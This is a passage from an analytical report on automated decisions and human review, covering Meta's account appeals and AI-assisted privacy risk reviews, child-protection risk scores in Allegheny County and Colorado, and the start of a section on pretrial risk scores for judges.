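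Meta's published error rates also depend heavily on whether it divides by all content or only by removals. For the third quarter of 2025, it said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. According to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, Meta reported *precision*, the share of removals that were correct, of above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. That still left at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. These figures cover posts under all of Meta's rules, so the error rate for accounts banned over child exploitation could be much higher or lower.

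### What an appeal needs

Meta says that people make the final decision when a user appeals against the disabling of an account. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a permanent ban, received more than 750 public comments. Many came from people who said that Meta had falsely accused them of child exploitation, and many complained that the company had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls these reports anecdotal, but if Meta does reject an appeal within moments, nobody can have read it carefully.

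The ban was justified, since the user had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Yet Meta acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The same system had wrongly closed Lucia's account and left this threat up, and both people needed connections to get the mistake corrected, in Lucia's case a reporter.

A user can supply a missing fact on appeal only if they know what they are accused of. Mark guessed correctly because he had photographed his son two days earlier, but Lucia had no such clue. A company shouldn't send a suspected abuse image back to the user, but it could give the date of the upload and the rule it believes the user broke. This might help a few offenders work out how the software found them, though less so once their accounts are closed and the police have the evidence.

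The user also needs a place to explain the context and someone to check the explanation. The Board recommends letting users give written reasons and perhaps choose from a list of exceptions, such as satire or news reporting. A parent could similarly choose "medical photograph" and ask the clinic to confirm the request. The Board adds that running a case through the same automated process again with the same information is useless. A second human reviewer who sees only the picture would have much the same problem. In 2024, human reviewers on Threads removed posts and accounts after a faulty tool didn't show them enough context, according to *Adam Mosseri acknowledges ‘mistakes’ in Threads’ broken moderation* (2024).

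Google now allows two appeals in such cases, and a user can add information for a Google reviewer to consider in the second. The company also says that it examines the surrounding content before deciding on a penalty, and that it may issue a warning or restrict some services instead of closing the account. These policies would in principle give someone in Mark's position a better chance. But Mark also appealed twice and supplied more evidence the second time, so the right to a second appeal matters less than whether reviewers now believe a clinic's letter or a police report over their own reading of the image.

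Independent review could put pressure on them to do so. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Meta sent it the relevant content in fewer than 100 of them, or about 2%. In some cases platforms said they couldn't find the content, and in others they sent only the short biography from the user's profile. When a platform sends nothing, the centre can decide for the user by default, but nobody has then examined the facts, and the centre's decisions are not binding.

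The centre disagreed with the platform in 35% of the account suspensions it was able to examine, which numbered fewer than 150 across all platforms. The overall error rate may differ, because users choose which suspensions to dispute and platforms largely determine which ones the centre can examine. The centre doesn't accept cases about child abuse material, presumably because it can't lawfully handle the images. European users therefore can't use this review to challenge the most serious accusation.

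Asking users for an explanation before reporting them would be risky, because a real abuser could use the warning to destroy evidence. But Google could have reported Mark immediately while preserving his data, letting him keep his phone number, and waiting until the police had finished before deciding whether to close his account permanently. That would have protected children just as well, and the investigator could have reached him.

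More careful appeals need not take much more time than the moderation companies already do. In the invented example, moderators who spend one minute on each of the 10,990 flagged images need about 183 hours, and they wrongly confirm 179 images. If each image leads to one closed account, and all 179 innocent users appeal along with 300 of the guilty ones, a reviewer who spends half an hour on each appeal needs about 240 hours. Most of that time would go on checking false explanations, and a reviewer who believed one of them could put a child at risk. A call to the clinic would expose many of the false stories about doctors, but Ryan had no clinic to call. An innocent user whose only defence is that he never posted such an image depends on the company to re-examine its own evidence.

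## Meta's automated privacy and safety reviews

Before Meta releases a new product or feature, it reviews what could go wrong, such as a leak of personal data or harm to children, and which safeguards the release needs. A mistake can affect everyone who uses the product, and none of them takes part in the review, whereas a wrongful ban harms one user, who can at least try to explain. Until recently people did almost all of the work in these reviews. Since 2025 Meta has automated much of it, though accounts differ on how many decisions people still make.

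### The agreements with the Federal Trade Commission

In 2012 Facebook, as Meta was then called, settled a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC had accused it of giving outside developers information that users thought they had shared only with a limited audience. Facebook agreed to run a privacy programme. In 2019 the government alleged that the programme was inadequate and that the company had misled users again. Facebook accepted a $5 billion settlement and stricter duties, which the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) lists.

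Before it introduces any new or modified product, Meta must assess the risks to users' personal information, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice. It must also record whether it approved the product, approved it on conditions or rejected it. Meta must write a fuller report for products with a "material risk", such as completely new products, products for minors and those that involve health or financial information. According to an FTC fact sheet, the written reviews go to an outside assessor, Meta's chief executive and, on request, the agency.

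The order doesn't require a person to conduct product reviews, but for monitoring outside developers it mentions both manual reviews and automated scans. Automating a product review therefore doesn't seem to violate the order, as long as the review still assesses the risks.

Meta's privacy programme also had problems when people did the reviews. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* recounts that in 2021 the assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, found that the foundations were in place but that gaps and weaknesses required substantial further work. The FTC redacted the findings on product reviews in the public version, so outsiders can't use them as a baseline for the automated system. In 2023 the FTC proposed to stop Meta from releasing anything new until the assessor confirmed that no material gaps remained. Meta has gone to court to prevent the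 FTC from reopening the case, and the dispute was still unresolved in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Meta argues that the court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

### What Meta has automated

Citing internal documents, Allyn and Bond reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, 2025). Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals (*Meta's risk evolution*, 2025). "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said, according to the IAPP's news report on the interview.

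In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, quotes a memo in which Michel Protti, the executive responsible for product compliance and privacy, said that automation had reduced the need for some roles. Meta didn't disclose how many jobs it cut, but Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100. In March 2026 Meta published Protti's description of the new system, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*.

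| Account | How Meta handles ordinary cases | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Documents seen by Allyn and Bond, May 2025 | The product team fills in a questionnaire, gets an "instant decision" and confirms that it has met the requirements | Some projects, such as those with new risks or where the team asks for a review |
| Meta's statement to Allyn and Bond, May 2025 | It automates only "low-risk decisions" | "Novel and complex issues" |
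| Sherman to IAPP, June 2025 | Software applies rules that people wrote in advance | Issues that the software flags or that no rule covers |
| Memo quoted by Shibu, October 2025 | Technology handles many routine risk decisions | "Complex" and "high-impact" tasks |
| Protti, March 2026 | AI does a first pass in most cases, with manual work as the fallback | Checks for accuracy, and the most novel and important cases |

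Sherman's denial and NPR's report conflict less than they seem to. If people write a rule and software applies it to a product that nobody examines, it may be true that no AI made a risk decision, but the decision was still automated, as it was with the Robodebt debts. The accounts do conflict on when a person reviews the product. In Sherman's example, software applies rules on deleting data and the product then goes to a final human review, but according to NPR's documents, most products reach a human reviewer only if the product team asks.

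What Meta means by "low-risk" is also unclear. NPR's documents show that it was considering automation for youth risk, AI safety and violent or false content, and Sherman confirmed that youth protection and AI governance were among the first areas. The claim could still be true, because some changes in these areas are harmless, such as a new font on a teenager's settings page. It depends on how Meta separates those changes from features that could hurt someone.

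Protti writes that the results of the new system are clear, but gives no error rates. He says that experts double-check the AI's work, but doesn't say whether they check every case or a few. The 90% figure was a plan, and it is unclear what share of reviews now end without a person looking at the product. A second 90% figure, in Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), concerns posts and advertisements. NPR's documents suggest that Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union, so the system may work differently there.

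### The sorting problem

If only the difficult products go to human reviewers, a person or an automated system must first recognise which products are difficult, which also requires a judgement about context.

Suppose Priya's team at a social media company changes the member list in online groups so that people who live near the viewer appear first. Priya honestly answers on the questionnaire that the feature collects no new data, sends nothing to outside companies, and isn't meant for children. The software classes the change as low-risk, which is right for a gardening club. But in a support group for people who have left violent partners, a man who has joined under a false name could learn from the new list that his former wife lives nearby. Priya may not know how people use the groups, and the questionnaire had no question about it.

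The FTC's categories don't resolve the question either. One of them covers a "material change in the collection, use, or sharing" of personal information. The company already had everyone's location and now uses it to order a list. Whether that change is material depends on who is in the group, which the sorting was meant to establish.

A language model might do better here than a fixed questionnaire, because it could ask Priya whether the list reveals where people live. But if she describes the change only as "more relevant member lists", a model or a human reviewer could easily miss the danger.

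Familiar features can also become dangerous in combination. Facebook had promised parents that children using Messenger Kids, its app for under-13s, could communicate only with contacts the parents had approved. The FTC alleges that, from November 2018, users of the ordinary Messenger app could add other people to video calls with these children, because the safeguards didn't work with a Messenger feature for extending calls. Facebook fixed this in January 2019, and a similar error appeared in May. Adding someone to a call isn't new, so a system that looked only for novelty would probably have approved it. These errors happened years before Meta automated its reviews, so they show how hard the sorting is for anyone and aren't evidence against AI in particular.

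### What an audit would find

Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions on projects that people do not assess. How much this helps depends on the size of the audit and what the auditors look at.

Protti puts the number of reviews at tens of thousands a year. Suppose there are 30,000, software decides 90% of them (27,000), and it wrongly rates 1% of those (270) as low-risk. If auditors check a random 5% of the automated reviews, or 1,350, their sample will include about 14 of the 270 mistakes on average. The products in the other 256 or so will stay in use unless something else reveals the problem.

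An audit of this size measures the error rate fairly well. The auditors would usually find between 7 and 21 mistakes, so they would estimate a rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%, and would notice if it rose to 5%. It is much worse at finding a particular dangerous product. If 5 of the 270 could cause serious harm, the chance that the audit includes none of them is

$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%$$

This also assumes that the auditors recognise every mistake they see. Auditors who read only the questionnaires might recognise half of the mistakes, about 7, and report an error rate of 0.5%, which would make the reviews look more accurate than they are.

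The company could find more mistakes by deliberately choosing which reviews to check. If 3,000 of the 27,000 reviews involve location, health or minors, and these contain half of the 270 mistakes, checking 1,350 of those 3,000 reviews would find about 61 mistakes. But this audit would miss any product whose connection to health or minors nobody had noticed, so the company would still need to check a random sample of the remaining reviews.

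### Tests of language models on privacy norms

Researchers have tested whether language models can tell an appropriate flow of personal information from an inappropriate one. Most of these tests use contextual integrity, the theory that helped explain what Google's moderator couldn't see. None of them covers Meta's system, but they suggest what might be difficult for such a system.

CI-Bench (2024) tests whether models can judge if disclosures in prepared dialogues and emails are appropriate. According to the summary in *IDP-Bench* (2026), models could generally identify the context but had trouble when a conversation covered several topics or moved between contexts. That weakness is relevant to product reviews because a single feature like Priya's serves both gardeners and abuse survivors.

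PrivacyLens, also from 2024, turns privacy norms into short stories and then into tasks for an AI agent, such as writing a message on a user's behalf. Leading models leaked private information in over 25% of interactions, and they often behaved differently when performing a task than when answering a question about it. Those models are now old, and the result is less worrying for an AI reviewer than for an assistant, since a reviewer mainly answers questions about somebody else's product. CIMemories (2025) gave models a memory of an invented user's personal details and found that the models frequently disclosed sensitive details in the wrong setting.

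Newer tests cover situations that the early ones left out. *IDP-Bench* involves information about several people, where one person's choice to share it exposes the others. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) uses paired cases that combine images with text. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), one language model tries to get private information from another in conversation. The researchers vary whether the situation calls for the information and whether the one asking has a legitimate role. The hardest case to judge may be one where the role is legitimate in a different setting, as when a patient's doctor asks about her illness at a school concert.

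*PrivaCI-Bench* (2025) compares flows of information with norms taken from legislation. This is probably closest to what Meta wants from its software, but *Position* (2025) argues that breaking a law is different from violating a privacy norm, and that many tests which claim to use contextual integrity measure legal compliance or the leakage of sensitive data instead. A model could apply every data protection law correctly and still approve Priya's list, which may well be lawful. A more useful test would give a model the original descriptions of products that later caused harm, mixed with descriptions of many that didn't, and count how many of each it flagged.

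### Benefits and objections

The case for automation is strongest for requirements that people already understand. Under its agreement with the FTC, for example, Meta must remove information from its servers within 120 days after a user deletes it, with some exceptions. Software can check every new product against a rule like this, while a busy reviewer may forget to. Protti adds that there are hundreds of data protection laws, which keep changing. The tool can also examine a proposal while engineers are still writing the code, when a change costs much less than just before launch.

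People who do less routine work could spend more time on difficult products. Daniel Barber, who runs a company that sells privacy software, similarly argues in Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025) that companies without enough staff end up taking legal risks. But Meta used at least part of the saving to employ fewer people, and it hasn't disclosed whether each difficult case now gets more expert attention or less.

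In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue against automation on behalf of EPIC, an American privacy organisation. They say that a risk assessment has to consider who will use a product and in what unexpected ways, and that AI can't identify new risks because it only reproduces patterns. The second claim is too strong, since a language model can suggest a danger that nobody at Meta has written down. Their worry about training data is more convincing, because a model trained on Meta's past approvals would tend to accept whatever Meta used to accept. It is not known whether Meta trained a model this way, and Sherman's account of rules written by people suggests a different method.

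One of their own examples complicates the argument for human reviewers. An internal policy allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and the staff who approved it included lawyers and the company's chief ethicist. They needed little help to see the risk, so in such a case it matters more whether anyone who can stop a product is willing to do so.

The new process seems to weaken that power. Reviewers could previously hold back a launch, but product teams now usually decide whether to ask for a manual review. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly by how quickly they launch. He had also seen some self-assessments turn into box-checking that missed significant risks. Asking for a review would delay Priya's feature, while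 if she skips it and someone is hurt, the harm may never be traced to her answers. Reviewers have the opposite incentive, because people blame them more readily for a harmful product than for a useful one that never appeared. That is a reason to limit what reviewers can block, but Meta could still let them, rather than product teams, choose which projects to examine.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want companies to publish their risk assessments so that outsiders can examine them. The FTC's assessor already receives a list of all Meta's privacy decisions each quarter, but the public doesn't. In August 2026, a court approved a settlement between Meta and 29 American states under which an independent auditor will evaluate Meta's new youth-safety measures and publish summaries, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children and Teens*. A similar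 summary for product reviews could include how many automated decisions the auditors examined and how many of those a person would have reversed.

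## Risk scores in child-protection screening

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive roughly four million calls a year about suspected child abuse or neglect. A worker or small team usually has a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to the family. In some counties, they also see a risk score that software calculates from government records. People decide on each of these reports, whereas some of Meta's product reviews end without a person examining the product. The people deciding also know what the caller said, which the software doesn't take into account.

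### What the caller says and what the records hold

Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh calls the hotline about six-year-old Noah. He has come to school hungry all week and says nobody is home when he goes to bed. The teacher knows that his father, who used to look after him in the evenings, moved out last month. She doesn't know that the county investigated the family twice when Noah was a baby, or that his mother later had treatment for depression. Those facts are in the county's records, which contain nothing about the past month.

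A call worker in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, can use both sources. The records hold hundreds of items on the people involved in a report, including benefits, criminal justice, behavioural health and earlier contact with child protection. Nobody can weigh all of that in a few minutes, so in August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how it worked at first:

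1. For each child in the report, one statistical model estimates the chance that the child will be placed outside the home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again.
2. The software converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers about a twentieth of cases, so a 20 means that the estimate is among the highest 5%.
3. The worker sees a single number, which is the highest score that any of the children gets from either model.
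4. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen shows the label "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

Because the software uses the highest score, a large family has more chances of reaching 18. If 15% of children scored that high and siblings' scores were independent, a family with four children would have a 48% chance of getting the label, compared with 15% for a family with one child. Siblings share much of their family history, so the real difference is smaller.

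Both models predict proxies for what the worker wants to know, which is whether Noah is in danger and whether a visit would help. The first predicts placement, which is an official decision, and the second predicts another report, which depends on whether someone such as a neighbour or teacher makes one. If two children are in equal danger and one lives among people who report more readily, the second model will tend to give that child a higher score. Such scores still contain information about danger. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found that children with higher scores from a similar tool in Colorado later had more of the hospital visits that can indicate maltreatment.

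### The Allegheny glitch

After the launch, the Allegheny software showed workers some wrong scores. Its database queries sometimes returned zero for things that were in the records, so a family like Noah's could appear to have no history. Other inputs changed later for ordinary reasons, for example when the county identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some were far off.

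De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the software should have shown, then compared the workers' decisions with both the recalculated scores and the ones it did show. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out reports without a score, those about families already under investigation, and those the county had to investigate by law, such as allegations of sexual abuse.

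Workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, probably because the county investigated as many as it had staff for. But they chose different ones. Among reports whose corrected score called for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, so they were not simply ignoring the tool. They were not obeying it either:

| Reports after the launch | Share investigated |
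|---|---|
| Screen showed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Screen showed the label by mistake | 57% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, which was right or too high | About 30% |

Workers did not simply follow the score on the screen. If they had, the last two rows would be about equal. When the corrected score called for the mandatory label, workers investigated at roughly the same rate regardless of the placement score shown, even when it was more than 12 points too low. They were less good at correcting scores that were too high. In the highest bracket, they clearly investigated such reports less often than others with the same shown score, but there was no clear difference in the lower brackets.

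The extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. When the displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited, compared with 15% for the other families they visited in that bracket. The family history that a call worker noticed could also have influenced the investigator, so this isn't quite independent confirmation.

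The glitch did not affect reports at random, which limits what the comparison can show. A score that was too low usually belonged to a family with more history than the software had counted, so a worker who read the file and never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern as one who looked at the score and recognised the mistake. It is also puzzling that investigations of the highest-risk families rose after the launch but hardly depended on the displayed score. Something other than the score may have changed the workers' behaviour, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference.

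The workers could also look up the lost records they were correcting for. If the software left out Noah's two earlier investigations, the worker could still find them in the database. Correcting such errors is a useful safeguard, but it differs from recognising that a correctly calculated score is a poor guide to a particular child. The corrected score is only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it isn't necessarily right.

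De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and staff who start with a score in front of them may not develop the same skill. The screen also didn't show which facts had gone into the score. With a list of inputs, workers might have noticed the glitch, or they might have decided they no longer needed to check the database.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

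Grimon and Mills avoided the problem of non-random errors by randomizing which families' scores the workers could see. The trial took place in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about six met each weekday morning. One member typically looked up the records while another took notes, and the team discussed each report until everyone agreed on a decision. The teams investigated about 30% of reports.

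The software predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. It used several hundred facts, mostly about the household's past contact with child protection, and by design none about the current allegation. Given one child who was later removed and one who was not, it would score the first higher about 76% of the time. The scale was easy to misread because a score of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal, while a score of 15 meant only 14%. The screen showed these percentages, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score.

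The researchers assigned each family to one of two groups the first time someone reported it during the trial, and the family stayed in that group if someone reported it again. The screen showed the scores for only one group. The final sample had 4,681 children on 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. It excluded about a third of the children the software had scored, for reasons such as having a sibling already in the trial or going to a team without the tool. In 238 cases a programming error had overwritten the child's group. The remaining children in the two groups had similar recorded characteristics.

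To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state, which neither the teams nor the software had seen. They counted visits from 30 days after the report, so that medical checks prompted by an investigation would not look like new injuries. The estimated effect on injuries became smaller between two versions of the paper:

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children analysed | 3,431 | 4,681 |
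| Change in injury visits per child | −0.060 | −0.034 |
| Relative change | −29% | −21% |
| p-value | Below 0.05 | 0.068 |

The 90% confidence interval for the later estimate runs from a reduction of about 2% to one of about 40%, and a 95% interval would just include no effect. A combined index of harm, which also covers events such as avoidable emergency visits and intentional injuries, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The *p*-value was 0.046, which means that if the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4.6% of the time.

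The change appears to come mainly from which children the researchers counted. The earlier version left out those first reported in the last months of the trial, because there was little time for injuries to appear in their records. Teams could also see everyone's scores once the trial ended, which made the two groups more alike. These are sensible reasons to leave those children out, but the researchers' preregistered analysis plan did not mention doing so. Including everyone removes the suspicion that they chose a favourable sample, though it probably also makes the effect look smaller than it was. The trial provides fairly good evidence that seeing the score helped, but only weak evidence of how much it helped.

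### Better decisions without following the score

Teams that saw risk scores seem to have chosen better which children to investigate, though they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. For every 300 children investigated, that is about 33 found injured instead of 18. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards when the team had seen the score, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

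Grimon and Mills use a simple model to explain how a score can improve decisions even if nobody follows it. A team forms an impression $m$ of a child's risk, which equals the true risk $r$ plus an error $\varepsilon$. Since the team knows that its impression may be wrong, its best estimate lies between $m$ and the average risk $\alpha$:

$$\text{estimate} = (1-\gamma)\,\alpha + \gamma\, m \qquad \gamma = \frac{V(r)}{V(r)+V(\varepsilon)}$$

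where $V$ is the variance and $\gamma$ measures how reliable the team's impressions are. Suppose the average risk is 10, Noah's true risk is 18, and the team's impression of him happens to be right. If its errors generally vary three times as much as real risk does, $\gamma$ is 0.25 and the team estimates his risk at 12. If a summary of the family's history helps the team to reduce its errors until they vary only as much as real risk, $\gamma$ rises to 0.5 and the estimate to 14. In the model, harm grows with the square of the underestimate, so it falls from 36 to 16.

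The notes from the teams' discussions weakly support this explanation. With the score available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (*p* = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to include words about time, such as "new" and "prior" (*p* = 0.039). The researchers suggest that the score saved teams effort in piecing together a family's past, so they could concentrate on what the call added, which in Noah's case would be his father's departure. But a team could also write "prior" because it was discussing what the score meant. A separate analysis used the topics in the notes to predict whether a team had seen the score, and was only slightly more accurate than guessing.

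Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those with question marks or words like "unclear" in the notes, or those discussed for at least 15 minutes. This also suggests that the score helped teams think, though Grimon and Mills accept that some of the benefit may have come from seeing any number at all.

### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the software made the decisions, because Colorado law sometimes requires an investigation whatever the score and sometimes rules one out. Grimon and Mills estimated the result instead. They took the children whose scores the teams had not seen, ranked them by score, and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30%. This gave four groups:

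| Team's decision | Algorithm's decision | Estimate of harm under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | The harm that occurred |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | The harm that occurred |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | The harm that occurred, as if the visit had made no difference |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | The harm that occurred minus an assumed benefit of a visit |

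The third row favours the algorithm, because it assumes that no child would have suffered from missing a visit. In the fourth row, the researchers tried a range of values for the benefit $R$ and calculated each child's harm as

$$\max(y_i - R,\ H_{\min})$$

where $y_i$ is the child's actual harm on the index and $H_{\min}$ is the value for a child with no relevant hospital visits. If $H_{\min}$ were −0.3, a child with a harm of 0.8 would come down to 0.3 with a benefit of 0.5, and to −0.3 with a benefit of 2.

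For realistic benefits, teams that saw the score did better than this favourable version of the algorithm, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The algorithm's real results would probably have been somewhat worse than the estimate, so the evidence leans towards the teams, but it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that people and the algorithm together made better decisions than either would have made alone. The trial also used a fairly simple model that received no information about the call. A language model could read the call notes along with the records, but we can't infer from this trial how well it would do.

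A second calculation is relevant to Allegheny's rule for high scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams could not see the score, compared with about 0.1 when they could (*p* = 0.070 for the difference). Requiring an investigation of every child with a 20 might therefore have helped teams that worked without scores, but would have added little once they could see them.

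### Weaker effects in another county

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) suggests that such gains are not automatic. It examines a different county, a large one in the western United States, that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, so whether a team had it depended partly on when someone had called.

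This is a weaker design than a randomised trial. The researchers had planned to compare how the morning and afternoon meetings changed after the launch, but the time records were too unreliable. The two kinds of meeting also handled somewhat different reports. Morning teams investigated 48% of their reports and afternoon teams 37%, but after statistical adjustment, use of the score was associated with an investigation rate about nine percentage points lower for low- and medium-risk families. Some of the low-risk families who were still investigated got a less formal assessment. There was no clear change for higher-risk families.

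The effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers had either learned what they could from the score or begun to disregard it. The color of the display also influenced decisions slightly. The screen turned from orange to red at a fixed level of predicted risk, and teams were more likely to investigate families just above that level than almost identical ones just below it.

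The researchers also found that the scores predicted later removals better than the teams' decisions did, and they propose that counties consider investigating every high-scoring family unless the team gives reasons not to. But this comparison measures the teams' decisions by how well they predicted removals, the proxy that the developers trained the software to predict. The teams were deciding whether the current allegation met the legal standard for an investigation.

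### Race and poverty

People worry that a score based on past decisions will repeat past discrimination. Haim and Vaithianathan summarize a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which found that the Allegheny tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in investigations, opened cases and removals from home. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that workers using such scores reduced racial disparities in the algorithm's decisions, partly by deliberately tempering its recommendations.

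These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The first compares people who decide with a score to people who decide without one, and the second compares people who decide with a score to the score alone. The people and the score may each correct some of the other's bias.

The Colorado trial had similar results. Teams working without the score investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. The gap was about 7 points when teams had the score, but the change was not statistically significant, and only 170 of the 4,681 children were recorded as Black. The clearest improvement was among Black children with low scores, an even smaller group. Relying on the algorithm alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, apparently without protecting them any better.

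Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a study in which scores led to more investigations of poorer families in some counties of a state and smaller disparities in others. Another, covering 121 counties, found smaller racial gaps but possibly more intervention in poor families. Both concerned scores that agencies use after deciding to investigate, so the findings may have little bearing on screening. Rhema Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool and co-wrote both the morning-and-afternoon study and the Allegheny study by Rittenhouse and colleagues. Her involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but more independent studies would help.

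### Objections on behalf of families

Some critics see these tools as part of a wider surveillance of the poor. A family that relies on public benefits and public clinics leaves records with the county, while a richer family with the same troubles may leave none. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among Allegheny families with the highest corrected scores, workers investigated those in poor and better-off neighbourhoods at similar rates. This offers some reassurance about how workers treated high-scoring families, but it doesn't show whether poverty had made a high score more likely.

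Disability raises a similar problem. The Allegheny tool used behavioural health records, so the treatment Noah's mother had for depression could have raised his score, even if she sought help early and recovered. A parent who expects this may avoid treatment, which could be worse for the child. But a serious untreated illness can put a child at risk, and a worker who never hears of it may misjudge the call. The Colorado developers left out disability, race and ethnicity, so their model cannot use them directly, though other records may reveal much the same information.

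Families also have little chance to correct a mistake. In Colorado, the score appeared only in the team's meeting, and families the team decided not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. Noah's mother cannot explain that his grandmother now comes every evening if nobody tells her about the call. There is a good reason not to tell families, because warning a violent parent could put a child in danger. If the team does investigate, Noah's mother can explain her situation to the investigator who visits her home, and in Colorado the investigator did not have access to the score.

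A needless investigation is harmful in itself because it is intrusive and often stigmatising. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a confirmed allegation after a formal investigation usually put the accused person on a state register, which could bar them from some jobs. A county could at least let families see and correct the records behind a score once the case is closed. That would be too late for the first decision, but it might stop the same mistake from raising the score again the next time someone reports the family. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that whether and how agencies tell families about their risk scores affects how fairly people think they have been treated.

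### When workers' discretion seems to help

The good results in Allegheny and Colorado most plausibly came from workers having information the software lacked. The Colorado score summarised the past, so a team had an obvious reason to depart from it when it conflicted with what the caller said about the present. Such information is much closer to Meehl's broken leg than a vague feeling about a family would be. Google's moderators, by contrast, looked at the same photograph as the software and knew little more about why the father had taken it.

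Knowing what the score left out probably also helped the Colorado workers. They had contributed to the tool's design, and their training included two examples of when not to follow the score. In one, a child with no history needed an investigation because the caller clearly described sexual abuse. In the other, a child with a long history did not need one because nothing in the call amounted to abuse or neglect under state law. The score is misleading in both cases because the software never receives the allegation.

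Grimon and Mills think that group discussion may have contributed too, since one member can notice what another has missed. Their evidence is weak. Larger teams seemed to benefit more from the score, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not assign team sizes at random. Allegheny's call workers also made useful corrections without a team meeting, although they needed a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores.

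No study varied these conditions to see which mattered, and they are evidently not enough by themselves. The western county also had team discussions and a score that left out the current allegation, yet the effects there were small and faded. Time and authority may also matter. Teams in Colorado spent about 20 minutes on a report and could reject the score. A compliance officer in the Robodebt scheme, by contrast, could see what was wrong but had no power to stop it.

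Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping some facts out of the software can make people more useful, because they know which part of the judgement is theirs. But if the software could analyse the call as well as the records, leaving the call out might mean overlooking children it would have identified. If the county included the call, the worker reading the same notes would have less to add, unless she rang the teacher back and asked who was at home with Noah that evening.

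## Judges and pretrial risk scores in the United States

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides within a few days whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score to help. Child-protection teams in the Colorado trial seemed to choose better when they could see a score, but the results for judges are less encouraging. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre (2026) concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often depart from the scores, and in one large study most of them did worse than the software would have done alone.

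### What the score contains and what the judge hears

A judge can release a defendant on a promise to return to court, attach conditions such as regular check-ins, or require *cash bail*, a deposit that the defendant loses by not returning. In some places the judge can also refuse release. A defendant who can't afford the deposit stays in jail, so high bail can have the same effect as refusing release. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* cites an estimate that detained defendants, who have not yet been convicted of the charge, lose about $30,000 each in earnings and government benefits.

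The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures created in 2013, estimates three risks: that the defendant will miss a court date, that the police will arrest them for a new offence, and that the new offence will be violent. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from a project that helps courts use the tool, lists its nine factors:

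- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
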